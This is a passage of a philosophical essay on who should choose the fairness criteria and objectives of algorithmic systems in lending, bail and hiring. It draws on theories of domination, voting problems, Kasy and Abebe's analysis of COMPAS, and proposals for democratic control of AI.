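In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) restates the modern version of this idea, that one agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire staff for speaking about politics but lets them speak freely at election time, so the staff speak only with the employer's permission.

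The complaint is serious when the power extends to basic liberties, such as communicating, moving house, obtaining resources and making contracts. Pettit holds that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere.

Iris Marion Young's account of domination, which Wielinga and Buijsman apply to AI, starts from institutions. She held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions without giving them comparable power in return. Others can do this directly or through the wider consequences of what they do. Young considered thorough social and political democracy the opposite of domination.

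The two accounts can call for different remedies. An enforceable ban on political firings would protect the staff from their employer, which is what Pettit's example requires. Young would also ask whether the staff had any part in making the rules they work under.

Applied to a fairness criterion, the argument runs as follows.

1. The criterion distributes burdens. In the first section's lending example, moving from equal precision to equal error rates spares 50 reliable applicants in group A and refuses 100 more in group B.
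2. Nothing forces the chooser to track the interests of the people who bear those burdens.
3. Those people cannot easily avoid the system.
4. The chooser therefore dominates them, however good its intentions.
5. The remedy is to give them control of the choice.

### Whether a burden is an interference

The arithmetic shows that a fairness criterion distributes burdens, but burdening someone is not always interfering with them. A court that jails a defendant removes most of the defendant's options, whereas a lender that refuses a loan leaves the applicant roughly where she was. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) quotes earlier work in which Pettit limited unjust interference to more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choices. Hamilton contrasts this with a passenger who unknowingly takes another person's favourite seat on the train.

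A lender that adopts equal precision may not want to harm anyone in group A, but it can work out that it will refuse about 150 reliable people in the group, so its resemblance to the unknowing passenger is limited. Since Pettit counts obtaining resources and making contracts among the basic liberties, a lender that could shut someone out of credit altogether would come close to dominating them. But his account fits bail and welfare investigations better than it fits an ordinary loan.

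Pettit holds that agents must know about their power in order to dominate, because someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not really able to. Oddly, this implies that a developer who chose a fairness criterion by habit, without noticing the choice, might not dominate anyone until somebody pointed it out. The people subject to the power need no such awareness, so an applicant can be dominated without knowing that software ranked her.

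Young's account covers lending more easily, because being refused a loan clearly changes the conditions in which someone acts. Wielinga and Buijsman also apply it to recruitment, border control and social media feeds. They admit that it is unclear how much influence a system must have over people's actions for the account to apply, but assume that the influence need not be total.

Without some threshold, the idea covers too much, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls "cheap domination". If taking the last seat in a café counts as domination, everyone dominates everyone, and being dominated gives nobody much of a complaint. A defender of Young's account can reasonably set a threshold that excludes café seats and includes mortgages, but people will disagree about whether credit cards meet it.

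### Good intentions and legal limits

Suppose a lender surveys its borrowers every year and adopts whichever fairness criterion they prefer. The lender is serving their interests, but it could stop next year, so by Pettit's standard they still depend on its goodwill.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is inferiority to another person, which depends partly on how the powerful behave. Pettit tests the disagreement on Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, a kind Torvald who regretted his power could solve it, but Pettit thinks Nora would still need a change in the law. The lender's borrowers would likewise need something more durable than an annual survey.

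Lenders face legal limits, however, and Pettit relies heavily on law to protect people from private power. Pettit adds that social norms and the fear of disgrace can sometimes protect them too. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that general laws leave important choices open, which is true of most current discrimination law. But a legislature could make those choices in a more specific law, without giving borrowers a vote.

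Whether that would end the domination depends on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the political theorist Frank Lovett once defended the view that power stops dominating when effective and publicly known rules constrain it, even if the people under it had no part in making them. On that view, a statute that fixed the criterion would be enough. But one group can write strict rules for another, as white legislators did in the American South under segregation. Pettit used to describe dominating power as power that nothing forces to track people's interests, but now prefers to describe it as uncontrolled power. Under the newer description, it matters more who controls the lender, and a regulator acting on the borrowers' behalf may not be enough.

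Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can reduce domination, because they have no will of their own and take discretion away from officials who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood. If a bank uses a fixed score, for example, a loan officer can no longer refuse someone out of spite. Sparks and Jayaram accept that customers must be able to challenge the bank's decisions, since otherwise the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators". Automation therefore takes power from many loan officers and concentrates it in whoever chooses the criterion.

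### Leaving for another lender

Someone who can easily find an equally good loan elsewhere depends little on any one lender. Kolodny thinks power is less objectionable when people can readily escape it, and Lovett's early work defined domination partly by how hard it is to leave. So competition is a good reply to the argument where lenders or employers use different systems, but a poor one where, as the previous section noted, they all buy the same score.

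Nineteenth-century labour republicans in the United States argued that a worker could leave any particular boss but could not earn a living without having one. Similarly, a family may be able to turn down any particular lender but still need a mortgage from one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and Lovett resist calling this domination unless a specific person or organised group holds the power. Lenders that each copy the industry's standard criterion without coordinating would not be such a group. Young's account would include them because it covers the structural consequences of what many people do separately.

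A defendant cannot take her case to a rival court, and a benefit claimant usually cannot apply to another welfare system. The argument is therefore strongest for courts and welfare agencies, where leaving is hardest and the interference is clearest, and weakest for a small lender with many competitors.

### From domination to a vote

Where someone dominates the people scored, those people need an effective check on whoever chooses the criterion, which could be a veto, a right to sue or a detailed statute. It doesn't follow that they should choose the criterion themselves. Young's account supports a vote more directly, because Young considers taking part in setting the rules valuable in itself.

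A vote can also create a new dominating power. Pettit describes a local council that tries to keep the public safe but would dominate the residents of one neighbourhood if it could discriminate against them. A panel of applicants drawn mostly from group B could likewise impose equal precision on group A year after year. Giving the panel the lender's power without checks would only change who held it, so the panel would need limits, such as minority vetoes or appeals to a court.

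### Being treated as an equal

Wielinga and Buijsman justify participation by the relationship between decision-makers and affected people, which they call a relational justification. They contrast it with outcome-based justifications, such as Holm's. On an outcome-based view, participation is good if it produces systems that discriminate less or meet more people's needs, so anyone who found a procedure that did this more reliably could drop participation.

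Suppose a lender could predict perfectly which criterion its borrowers would choose after a long and careful discussion, and adopted that criterion without asking them. Someone who defends participation only for its outcomes would have no objection, since the borrowers would get the same loans as if they had decided. Wielinga and Buijsman would object that nobody listened to the borrowers or had to answer to them. Outcomes still matter in their account, so a respectful procedure would not excuse a cruel result, but they accept that fair treatment can sometimes justify a result that is not the best.

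They base this view on Young's theory of domination and on research since the 1970s on courts and workplaces, which found that people care about how a decision is made as well as whether it favours them. People cared especially about "voice", an opportunity to be heard, and "benevolence", the decision-maker's evident willingness to consider their needs. They also take respectful treatment by a judge as a sign that their community values them.

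The court research does not establish that people subject to a system should have a right to decide. Litigants can have voice and meet with benevolence even though the judge decides the case. The research also measures perceived fairness, and a skilful company could make people feel heard while ignoring them. Wielinga and Buijsman try to prevent this by requiring effective representation, so that decision-makers give people's views due weight. To justify giving people a share of actual control, they need the argument from domination, which has the weaknesses described above.

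### An experiment with snacks

Part of their evidence comes from an experiment on dividing food. For *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) recruited 71 people around a university and put them in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 apiece, which the participants could keep. Participants privately distributed points among the items, and Spliddit, a public website for fair division, allocated the items.

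The participants first rated the fairness of the result straight after the allocation. They rated it again after seeing an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's points and items. Then they tried out other allocations individually, discussed the result, and had the chance to change it together before rating it a third time.

Explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself persuade people that the result was fair. The table reassured some participants, but others lowered their ratings when they saw that the points were unevenly spread. People rated the result as fairer when they could change it, although only about five of the 23 groups (22%) did. The share that changed nothing, 78%, is the figure rounded to 80% earlier.

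One relational explanation is that people valued having a say and being listened to, and the interviews offer some support for this. Twenty-six participants mentioned being acknowledged by other people in the discussion, and one said it felt fairer because there were "people behind the words". Another did not get the item she most wanted but appreciated that someone had offered her two others, even though she did not want them.

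Alternatively, people may have used their control to check the algorithm's work. Seventeen participants said trying alternatives had made them realise the original allocation might be the best available. One said trying to change it had made her more certain of the result. If this is the main explanation, the experiment supports letting people test alternatives, but it gives little reason to think they value control for its own sake.

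The design cannot separate these explanations because everyone went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined testing, discussion and the power to change the result. A better test would let some groups explore alternatives but not adopt them, and let others change the result without the tool for exploring.

Groups that left the allocation unchanged were not always satisfied with it. In one group, a participant wanted to give away an item and another wanted to accept it. A third remarked that the giver's points would fall sharply, which made the receiver uncomfortable, and the group changed nothing. Eleven participants found it hard to go against the algorithm's numbers, and seven found it hard to voice dissatisfaction when they had done well by those numbers.

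Supporters of participation should also worry that it can shift blame onto the participants. Once people saw how their own points had affected the allocation, some stopped holding the algorithm responsible. One said that if you feel the result is unfair, "that's your fault". A lender that let borrowers vote on a criterion could blame them for the refusals that followed, even if the lender had written the options.

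Another limitation is that the groups could reassign items, such as a bag of crisps, but could not change the criterion used to evaluate the allocation. Spliddit maximises the product of everyone's points, and eight participants had a different idea of fairness. The experiment also involved small stakes and a few people who could talk face to face. People refused a mortgage might want more control, or they might be less willing to give anything up for a stranger.

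### Who is affected by a bail decision

Giving the decision to the people affected requires identifying them. Wong appeals to the all-affected principle, which the political scientist Robert Dahl helped make prominent. It holds that those significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through representatives.

Wong also cites the view that it is normally wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their consent, but notes doubts about whether consent suits collective decisions. Those doubts are well founded here. A vote would at least produce a decision, whereas requiring everyone's consent could leave the court with no criterion, because a defendant could veto equal precision and a crime victim could veto equal error rates.

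But a vote needs a list of voters. The political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out that a group cannot settle its own membership democratically, because it would first have to settle who may vote on that. Theorists call this the boundary problem. Robert Goodin added that who is affected can depend on what the group decides, and even on which options it considers. He therefore argued that the vote should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everybody.

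Bail shows how hard it is to identify everyone a system affects. Defendants may lose their jobs or homes while they wait in jail. Past victims may fear the person who hurt them. Neighbours have an interest in safety, but also in not seeing parents and workers jailed needlessly. Some of the burden may also fall on future victims, and nobody can yet identify them or next year's defendants.

The safest electorate is therefore everyone who lives in the county. But nearly the same people already elect the county's government, so the proposal begins to resemble the case for legislatures. Unlike an ordinary election, a referendum would ask voters only about the criterion, but it would give defendants no more power than anyone else.

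A narrower rule would include only the people whom a decision coerces. Defendants alone would choose the criterion, since the court can use the score to jail them but not their neighbours. They would have good reason to favour a tool that flagged almost nobody, and victims would have no vote. Pretrial detention is coercive enough to give defendants a special claim to a say in the choice, but other people still have claims too.

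### Votes in proportion to stakes

A compromise is to give more votes to those with more at stake, an idea that the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have defended for democratic decisions in general. A county might have 1,000 defendants a year, 50 recent victims of violent crime and 100,000 other residents. If each defendant got 20 votes, each victim 100 and each other resident one, the defendants would have 20,000 votes, the victims 5,000 and the other residents 100,000, or 80% of the total. Each defendant would need more than 105 votes for the defendants to outvote everyone else.

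Somebody has to decide between 20 votes and 106 by comparing weeks in jail with a slightly higher risk of burglary for each of many households. Choosing a fairness criterion requires much the same comparison, so whoever sets the weights may settle the outcome before anyone votes. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes.

If votes on a lending algorithm were weighted by stake, the lender's shareholders might claim votes in proportion to their losses on bad loans. Anyone who wants to exclude them has to argue that some stakes should count for more than others of the same size, for instance because a family's need for a home matters more than a shareholder's return.

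A rough version of the scheme may still be worth using. A county could reserve a third of the seats on a bail panel for people who have been defendants and a third for victims. Nobody could prove these shares were right, but they would prevent the other residents from deciding everything. The members would also represent people who had not chosen them. Wielinga and Buijsman note that a lottery may produce representatives who resemble the people they represent, while an election may produce representatives those people accept more readily.

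### A majority against every criterion

Even if people agree on who votes, the vote may not produce a winner. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank equal precision (P), equal error rates (E) and equal selection rates (S). One group ranks them P > E > S, another E > S > P, and the last S > P > E. Two-thirds of the voters prefer P to E, two-thirds prefer E to S, and two-thirds prefer S to P. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

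The voters could compare two criteria first, then compare the winner with the remaining one. The result depends entirely on the order.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Criterion adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against E | P | P against S | S |
| E against S | E | E against P | P |
| S against P | S | S against E | E |

The criterion voted on last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the result while letting everyone vote freely. Vendors already have a form of this agenda-setting power. If the existing criterion comes last, as the status quo often does in legislatures, the lender keeps it. Awarding two points for each first place and one for each second does not help, because all three criteria then tie.

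Cycles are not inevitable. If the last group ranked the criteria S > E > P instead, E would beat both rivals, whatever the order of the votes. Nobody would rank it last, so it could serve as a compromise. Discussion of the kind Wong recommends could help break a cycle if it changed some voters' rankings in this way. Otherwise the voters need a tie-breaking rule, and they should agree on one before anyone knows whom it will favour.

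Even when a vote has a clear winner, the same group may lose every time. Pettit reports Kolodny's test for equal influence, which two people pass if their votes are equally likely to decide the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Kolodny concedes that this assumption is unrealistic. If group A makes up 30% of the applicants and group B, the other 70%, always votes together, everyone in group A passes the test but loses every vote on which the groups disagree.

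### Who does the work

Participation may exploit the disadvantaged people who take part, and take up time they may not have. Wielinga and Buijsman take this objection seriously, drawing on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who warns that institutions often collect knowledge from disadvantaged people mainly to benefit themselves. A lender's panel might explain why borrowers in one district pay late, which could help the lender sell a more profitable product without changing who gets a loan.

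Exploitation can take subtler forms. Pohlhaus compares expecting excluded groups to repair an institution's ignorance with expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. An institution may also invite people to speak and then apply standards they cannot meet. For instance, a panel that asks for experiences of everyday racism may require a witness to prove that each incident was not a misunderstanding. Refusing to take part can also be hard. A claimant may hesitate to turn down the agency that pays her benefits, or worry that other claimants will suffer if nobody describes their situation.

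Besides paying participants, Wielinga and Buijsman would record what participants say so that others can check whether it had any effect. They would let participants raise their own concerns, and would have decision-makers learn about people's lives without relying on those people to teach them everything. They think it would be unfair to ask for participation where it could not be effective. Another reason they prefer governance to design is that governance gives people control to use for their own ends. This favours a binding vote over repeated consultation, which can take as much of people's time and give them nothing in return.

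Their claim that paid participation would be no more exploitative than other paid work is less reassuring. Young, whose theory they use, treated the exploitation of workers as a central example of injustice. Payment from the lender would also give it power over the panel, much as Pettit's employer has power over the staff. Members who feared losing their fees might avoid criteria that the lender disliked. Paying them with public money, as courts pay jurors, would avoid that dependence.

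## The case for changing who controls the system's objective

Even if a publicly funded panel of borrowers had a binding vote on the fairness criterion, it would still only be constraining a system that the lender built to make money. Some critics therefore consider the criterion a minor decision. They think the major decision is the choice of objective function, the quantity the system maximises, and they want to change who makes that choice.

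In 2020, the machine learning researcher Pratyusha Kalluri urged people to stop asking whether AI is good or fair and ask how it shifts power. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues endorse Kalluri's view that ethical work should move power from the most to the least powerful and improve the material conditions of the most marginalised people. They add that treating fairness as a number in a table may suit privileged people whom AI systems do not affect, and that "debiasing" a data set can make a problem look solved while its causes remain.

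Judging changes to COMPAS by their effect on power gives different results from judging them by fairness. Adjusting the scores to equalise error rates would have spared many black defendants a wrongful label, but Northpointe, the county and the judges would have kept all their powers. Giving defence lawyers the right to have a score struck out would have shifted some power to defendants, even if every score had stayed the same. Answering Kalluri's question about power requires some way of measuring it, and the answer would not settle which of the two changes defendants should prefer.

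### A profit-maximiser that passes the test

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ask who gets to pick the objective function, and use a simple model to explain why this matters. A decision-maker, such as an employer, chooses people so as to maximise

E[W(M − c)]

W is 1 for each applicant the employer hires and 0 for everyone else. M is the applicant's "merit", which here means only what the employer cares about, such as the value of the person's work. The cost of hiring someone is c, and E is the average over all applicants, so the whole expression is the employer's profit per applicant. The employer maximizes this profit by hiring everyone whose expected merit is greater than c.

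Suppose a good worker produces 1, a bad worker produces nothing, and hiring either costs 0.5. Because of unequal schooling, 60% of the applicants in group A would be good workers, compared with 80% in group B. An employer that cared only about profit and could predict perfectly would hire all the good workers and nobody else. Precision would be 100% and error rates would be zero in both groups, so the employer would satisfy both criteria at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

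Kasy and Abebe conclude that these fairness criteria take the decision-maker's own goal as the moral standard. Under equal precision, a decision can be unfair only if the employer gives up profit out of prejudice, relies on bad data or predicts imperfectly.

This criticism does not apply to equal selection rates, which Kasy and Abebe treat separately because that criterion does not refer to merit. The employer in the example would hire 60% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The rule already conflicts with the employer's goal to some extent, which may partly explain the political opposition to it.

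### How a fairer rule can increase inequality

Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of fairness criteria such as equal precision. For each limit, they give an invented example in which a decision becomes fairer by such a criterion while inequality grows.

These criteria are limited because they legitimise any inequality that merit seems to justify. Suppose the employer described above at first knows only which group each applicant belongs to. Expected merit is 0.6 in group A and 0.8 in group B, both above the cost of 0.5, so the employer hires everyone. Precision is then 60% in group A and 80% in group B, which counts as unfair under these criteria. If the employer buys software that predicts merit perfectly, precision becomes equal, but 40% of group A and 20% of group B lose their jobs.

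The criteria also leave out inequality outside the algorithm. In the second example, a government pays employers to hire people from a disadvantaged group, then abolishes the subsidy. A job pays 1, and everyone in the advantaged group has another 1 of income from elsewhere. The four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, good worker | 1 (hired) | 1 (hired) |
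| Disadvantaged, bad worker | 1 (hired) | 0 (not hired) |
| Advantaged, good worker | 2 (hired) | 2 (hired) |
| Advantaged, bad worker | 1 (not hired) | 1 (not hired) |

With the subsidy, half of the disadvantaged people hired are good workers, compared with all of the advantaged people hired. Ending the subsidy makes precision equal but leaves a quarter of the applicants with nothing.

Finally, the criteria compare groups and ignore inequality within them. Suppose group A contains equal numbers of people who produce 0, 1, 2 and 3, while half of group B produces 1 and the other half produces 2. Each worker costs 0.7, so the employer hires everyone who produces at least 1. Its workers from group A produce 2 on average, and those from group B produce 1.5. If a law requires these averages to be equal, the employer does best by dismissing everyone in group B who produces 1, although equally productive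 people in group A keep their jobs.

The employer could also obey this law by hiring the people in group A who produce nothing. Both averages would then be 1.5, everyone would have a job, and inequality would fall. For every four applicants from each group, this would cost the employer 0.7, whereas dismissing two workers from group B costs it 0.6. The law permits both, so the employer chooses between them according to its objective. Someone who controls the criterion but not the objective could therefore win the vote and still get the opposite of what they wanted.

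These examples prove that fairness and equality can conflict, but not that they often do. They also leave out some costs. Somebody paid for the subsidy, and an employer that hires people who produce less than they cost may not survive.

### Jail time under three versions of COMPAS

Kasy and Abebe looked for the same conflict in the Broward County data by comparing the actual COMPAS scores with two alternatives. In an "affirmative action" scenario, they lowered every black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In a "perfect predictability" scenario, they gave a score of 10 to everyone who reoffended within two years and a 1 to everyone else. They treated scores above 4 as flags, estimated how much a flag increases a defendant's time in jail, and used that estimate to predict jail time in each scenario.

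| Scenario | Precision, black defendants | Precision, white defendants | Mean days in jail, black defendants | Mean days in jail, white defendants | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Status quo | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect predictability | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 |

Moving from affirmative action to the status quo narrows the gap in precision from 12 points to four but nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time. Perfect prediction makes precision exactly equal and leaves the racial gap in jail time almost unchanged, but it increases inequality among defendants as a whole. The spread of the middle half of jail times grows from 25 days to 60.

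The affirmative action scenario is less attractive than it looks from the smaller gap in jail time alone. Compared with the status quo, black defendants spend about four days less in jail and white defendants about seven days more, so roughly two-thirds of the narrowing comes from jailing white defendants for longer. A county that cared about defendants of both races would look for a way to reduce black defendants' jail time without increasing white defendants' jail time.

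The estimates also rest on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that among defendants of the same race, sex and age with similar criminal records and charges, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. For example, if unemployed defendants tend to get higher scores and judges would have kept them in jail for longer anyway, the estimate wrongly attributes the extra time to the score. The size of the effects is also doubtful, because perfect prediction raises the average time in jail from 44 to 57 days even though it flags about the same share of defendants and the estimated effect of a flag differs little from one defendant to another.

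### Reading power from decisions

Kasy and Abebe measure power by working backwards from a decision rule to the priorities that would justify it. A welfare weight is the importance a decision-maker gives to a unit of gain for a particular person. If treating someone costs c, a decision-maker who wants the best result treats the people whose weight multiplied by their gain is greater than c. So everyone treated must have a weight above c divided by their gain, and everyone left out must have a weight below it.

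Suppose a job training scheme costs 10 per person. It accepts people who would gain 20 from it and rejects others who would gain 50. This makes sense only if the weight on the first group's gains is above 10/20, or 0.5, and the weight on the second group's is below 10/50, or 0.2. A unit of gain for the first group therefore counts more than two and a half times as much as one for the second.

Kasy and Abebe suggest that these implied weights are one measure of people's effective social power, but the weights seem to be a better measure of who benefits. They would be the same whether the people accepted for training lobbied for their places or a kind official felt sorry for them. By this measure, even the Roman slave with an indulgent master would be powerful. And if the official did not know who would gain most, the weights would reflect that ignorance rather than the official's priorities.

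Auditors can check an institution's account of itself against the priorities its decision rule implies. If a welfare office claims to put the poorest first but uses a rule that makes sense only if their gains count for little, it should explain the discrepancy. The audit itself requires somebody to decide which outcome matters, how to measure inequality, and whether to count only the people scored or the whole population.

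### Kasy's means of prediction

*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025) extends the argument from a single decision-maker to the economy. Kasy argues that the people who control the resources needed to build AI systems choose what those systems maximise. These resources are data, computing power, technical expertise and energy. Kasy calls them the means of prediction, echoing Marx's "means of production".

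Kasy thinks that when AI harms people, it has usually done what its owners wanted. A hiring algorithm may raise profits by rejecting people who probably care for children or elderly relatives. Economists and computer scientists often count a rejection as biased only if hiring the person would have been more profitable, and by that standard these rejections are fair. Equal precision for carers might not help them much, because employers could already count the hours carers spend on care against them when measuring who is a good worker.

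Kasy's chapter *The political economy of AI* states the argument as four premises. AI systems maximise a single measurable objective. People have different objectives, so these systems create winners and losers. Judging a system for society as a whole means weighing some people's gains against others' losses. Democratic control is needed to align the system's objective with social welfare. The fourth premise does not follow from the others, since a regulator or a court could do the weighing. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of the book, reports that Kasy also values democratic control in itself, because AI increasingly shapes decisions that affect everyone.

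How much each resource matters depends on the system. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, explains that large language models improve with more data and computing power, though each addition helps less than the last. Companies have therefore competed on scale, which Kasy says has made it impossible for non-commercial organisations to keep up. The values of the companies' owners enter the models most explicitly after the initial training, when people rate a model's answers by criteria the company has set. This matters to applicants if an employer screens them with a language model that only a few companies could have built.

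Tools that score borrowers or defendants can be simple to build. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, points out that many kinds of model require little more than coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. A university with the court records could build a rival to COMPAS, but it could not make Broward County use it. In bail and welfare, power over the objective comes mainly from the authority to jail people or stop their payments. Kasy allows for this, saying that people with social power, for example in criminal justice, also set objectives.

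Kasy doubts that individual rights over data would change much. Machine learning finds patterns across people, so if a borrower withholds her data, the lender still has a model trained on everyone else's. Kasy therefore wants people to govern data collectively, as data trusts and cooperatives attempt to do. People with some leverage over the companies could bring about change. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott a product, journalists can expose it, and judges and legislators can change the rules on competition, privacy and discrimination.

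For the longer term, Kasy favours democratic decisions in workplaces and at the national and global levels. He suggests choosing decision-makers by lot, or letting people vote directly or delegate their vote. He acknowledges that the book doesn't offer a detailed plan.

Reviewers disagree about Kasy's proposal to explain what a system maximises, not only its individual decisions. Spring Magazine's reviewer considers the discussion of explainability the book's greatest contribution to progressive movements. Tao thinks it underestimates the technical problem, because a model can rely on hidden proxies that nobody could infer from its stated objective. If Tao is right, a public that had chosen the objective would still need to test how the system's mistakes were distributed across groups. Tao also worries that AI-generated misinformation could weaken the public debate on which democratic control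 depends.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) observes that its own research community chooses what fair algorithms maximise, and questions whether it should have this power. It suggests asking oppressed groups what their communities need. Such consultation would fall well short of the control Kasy wants.

### Contesting the whole system

Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* also uses perfect prediction to argue that the fairness criterion is the wrong thing to contest. In Kasy and Abebe's scenario of perfect prediction, the tool flags 52% of black defendants and 40% of white defendants. If judges jailed everyone it flagged, they would make no errors but still jail a larger share of black defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so jailing people on this basis would punish black communities for conditions that others imposed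 on them.

Green argues that the conflict between fairness criteria is troubling only when an oppressed group has the unwanted property more often and the institution punishes people who have it. Reformers can change either condition. In college admissions, they could give black and white children more equal schooling, or create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that less depends on getting in. A court could respond to a high score with a free ride to the next hearing instead of jail. Wrongly flagging a defendant would then do little harm, and it would matter much less which criterion the tool satisfied.

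Most people who choose a criterion lack the power to make these reforms. A lender, for example, cannot equalise schooling. A court could stop jailing people because of a score, but until it does, defendants have good reason to care who bears the errors.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Many people would still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed. Narayanan argues that fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes a decision, including its staff, its appeals process and its purpose, and that an algorithm's statistics reveal little about whether that institution is fair.

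An applicants' panel that secured equal selection rates or equal error rates from hiring software might gain very little, because a tool that chose applicants at random would satisfy both criteria. One tool that assesses video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after investigators digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders audit whether its product can predict job performance. People subject to a system sometimes reject it altogether for reasons like these, as a council of welfare recipients in Amsterdam did with a fraud model.

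Narayanan grants that complaints about discrimination have had some success. Amazon, for instance, scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias. But Narayanan thinks such cases are few and many others raise political questions. In 2016, Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in the chosen neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not scholars, should decide how far the company should go to make up for centuries of injustice. Narayanan also warns that redistribution is unpopular with the American public. Letting the public choose the objective might therefore disappoint those who expect it to choose more equality.

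### When nobody chose the outcome

Kasy's remedy works best when someone identifiable controls the objective. Lin's *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* describes a different situation, drawing on Iris Marion Young's theory that many people who follow accepted rules and pursue legitimate goals can together put others at a systematic disadvantage, which she calls structural injustice. For example, engineers use the best medical data they can find, a hospital buys the resulting system, and doctors follow its advice. Black patients may still get less care, though nobody intended this. Giving patients control of the engineers' objective would not change the gaps in the data or the hospital's routines.

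Lin distinguishes three meanings of "democratising AI": making it cheaper to use, involving more people in building it, and governing it democratically. Only the third directly concerns who decides. Technology companies use the phrase for all sorts of activities, and Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which people are less likely to examine what a company is doing because the label is attractive. A vendor could offer its hiring software free to every small business in the country, call this democratisation, and still be the only one to choose the software's objective.

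### Weak and strong democratic control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets out two degrees of democratic control. The weak form covers only the state's own use of AI. A government would have to disclose each system, such as a risk assessment tool, and its purpose, obtain specific legal authority for it, and accept supervision by a body independent of the executive. The model for this body is a separate "control" branch of government with the power to audit and censure officials, which the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen proposed and Taiwan partly adopted.

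The strong form would extend to private systems and give affected people binding power over them. A national citizens' assembly would set the general purposes AI may be used for, and other assemblies would make rules for sectors such as social care or policing. An assembly on lending might include borrowers, lenders and their staff.

Even under strong control, members would decide what values a system should embody and where it may be used, but would not usually choose a technical measure. They could also pass rules that only certain fairness criteria satisfy. Experts would still make much of the choice among criteria, though with clearer instructions than most developers have now.

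Those instructions are hard to write. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot usefully rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they discover their priorities by choosing between particular policies. An assembly that told developers to respect both liberty and public safety would give them almost no guidance on whom to release. It would do better to compare two or three working versions of a bail system and choose the one whose results its members could defend.

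The public can also contribute without an assembly. In a survey that Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. People's answers about imaginary crimes may not match how they would feel about real ones. But if a court accepted this conclusion, defendants would benefit far more than they would from a switch from equal precision to equal error rates.

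Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that democratic decisions are costly and that there are thousands of AI systems, many of them unimportant, so assemblies would have to concentrate on those with the most power over people's lives. They would also need advice from competing experts, because a single group of advisers could steer them. Lin asks whether governments and companies would follow all of an assembly's conclusions or only those that suited them. This risk is a good reason to make the conclusions binding.

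### Profit and majority rule

Little of this argument is specific to AI. Banks refused people loans in pursuit of profit long before they had software, and Kasy and Abebe's model applies equally well to a loan officer with a rule book. But automation requires someone to state the objective explicitly, so other people can demand to see it, and it lets one vendor's objective govern decisions at many firms at once. These differences are good reasons for disclosure and for closer regulation of dominant vendors. They are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a bank's owners are entitled to set its goals, and people who favour workplace democracy already had reasons to favour it before machine learning existed.

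Public control could also leave minorities worse off. A lender that cares only about profit has a reason to lend to any reliable borrower, and loses money if it turns some away out of prejudice. A prejudiced majority that controlled a public lender might accept those losses or not notice them. Lin also cites research finding that American policy often serves industry and the rich instead of the working and middle classes. The profit motive doesn't reliably protect minorities either, since 40% of group A lost their jobs when prediction improved. A public body would need enforceable minority rights, as would a panel that chose only the criterion.

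A system with a new objective would still need a fairness criterion. Suppose a city set up a public lender to help as many families as possible buy homes they could keep. The impossibility theorems would apply to this lender too, so its managers, or the public, would have to decide which families should bear its mistakes.

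## Which criteria people choose when they are asked

Several of the proposals above would let borrowers, defendants or the public choose the fairness criterion. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether people without technical training can understand the options, since otherwise a vote will mostly reflect the views of whoever explained them. It also depends on whether they would choose differently from developers. If not, the vote will not change who gets a loan. Researchers have studied both questions since at least 2018, mostly with small groups of volunteers and imaginary decisions.

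### Early experiments

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people online about three rules for lending. The first treats similar applicants similarly, the second never favours a worse applicant over a better one, and the third makes an applicant's chance of approval proportional to their chance of being the best choice. People tended to prefer the third rule, which resembles calibration.

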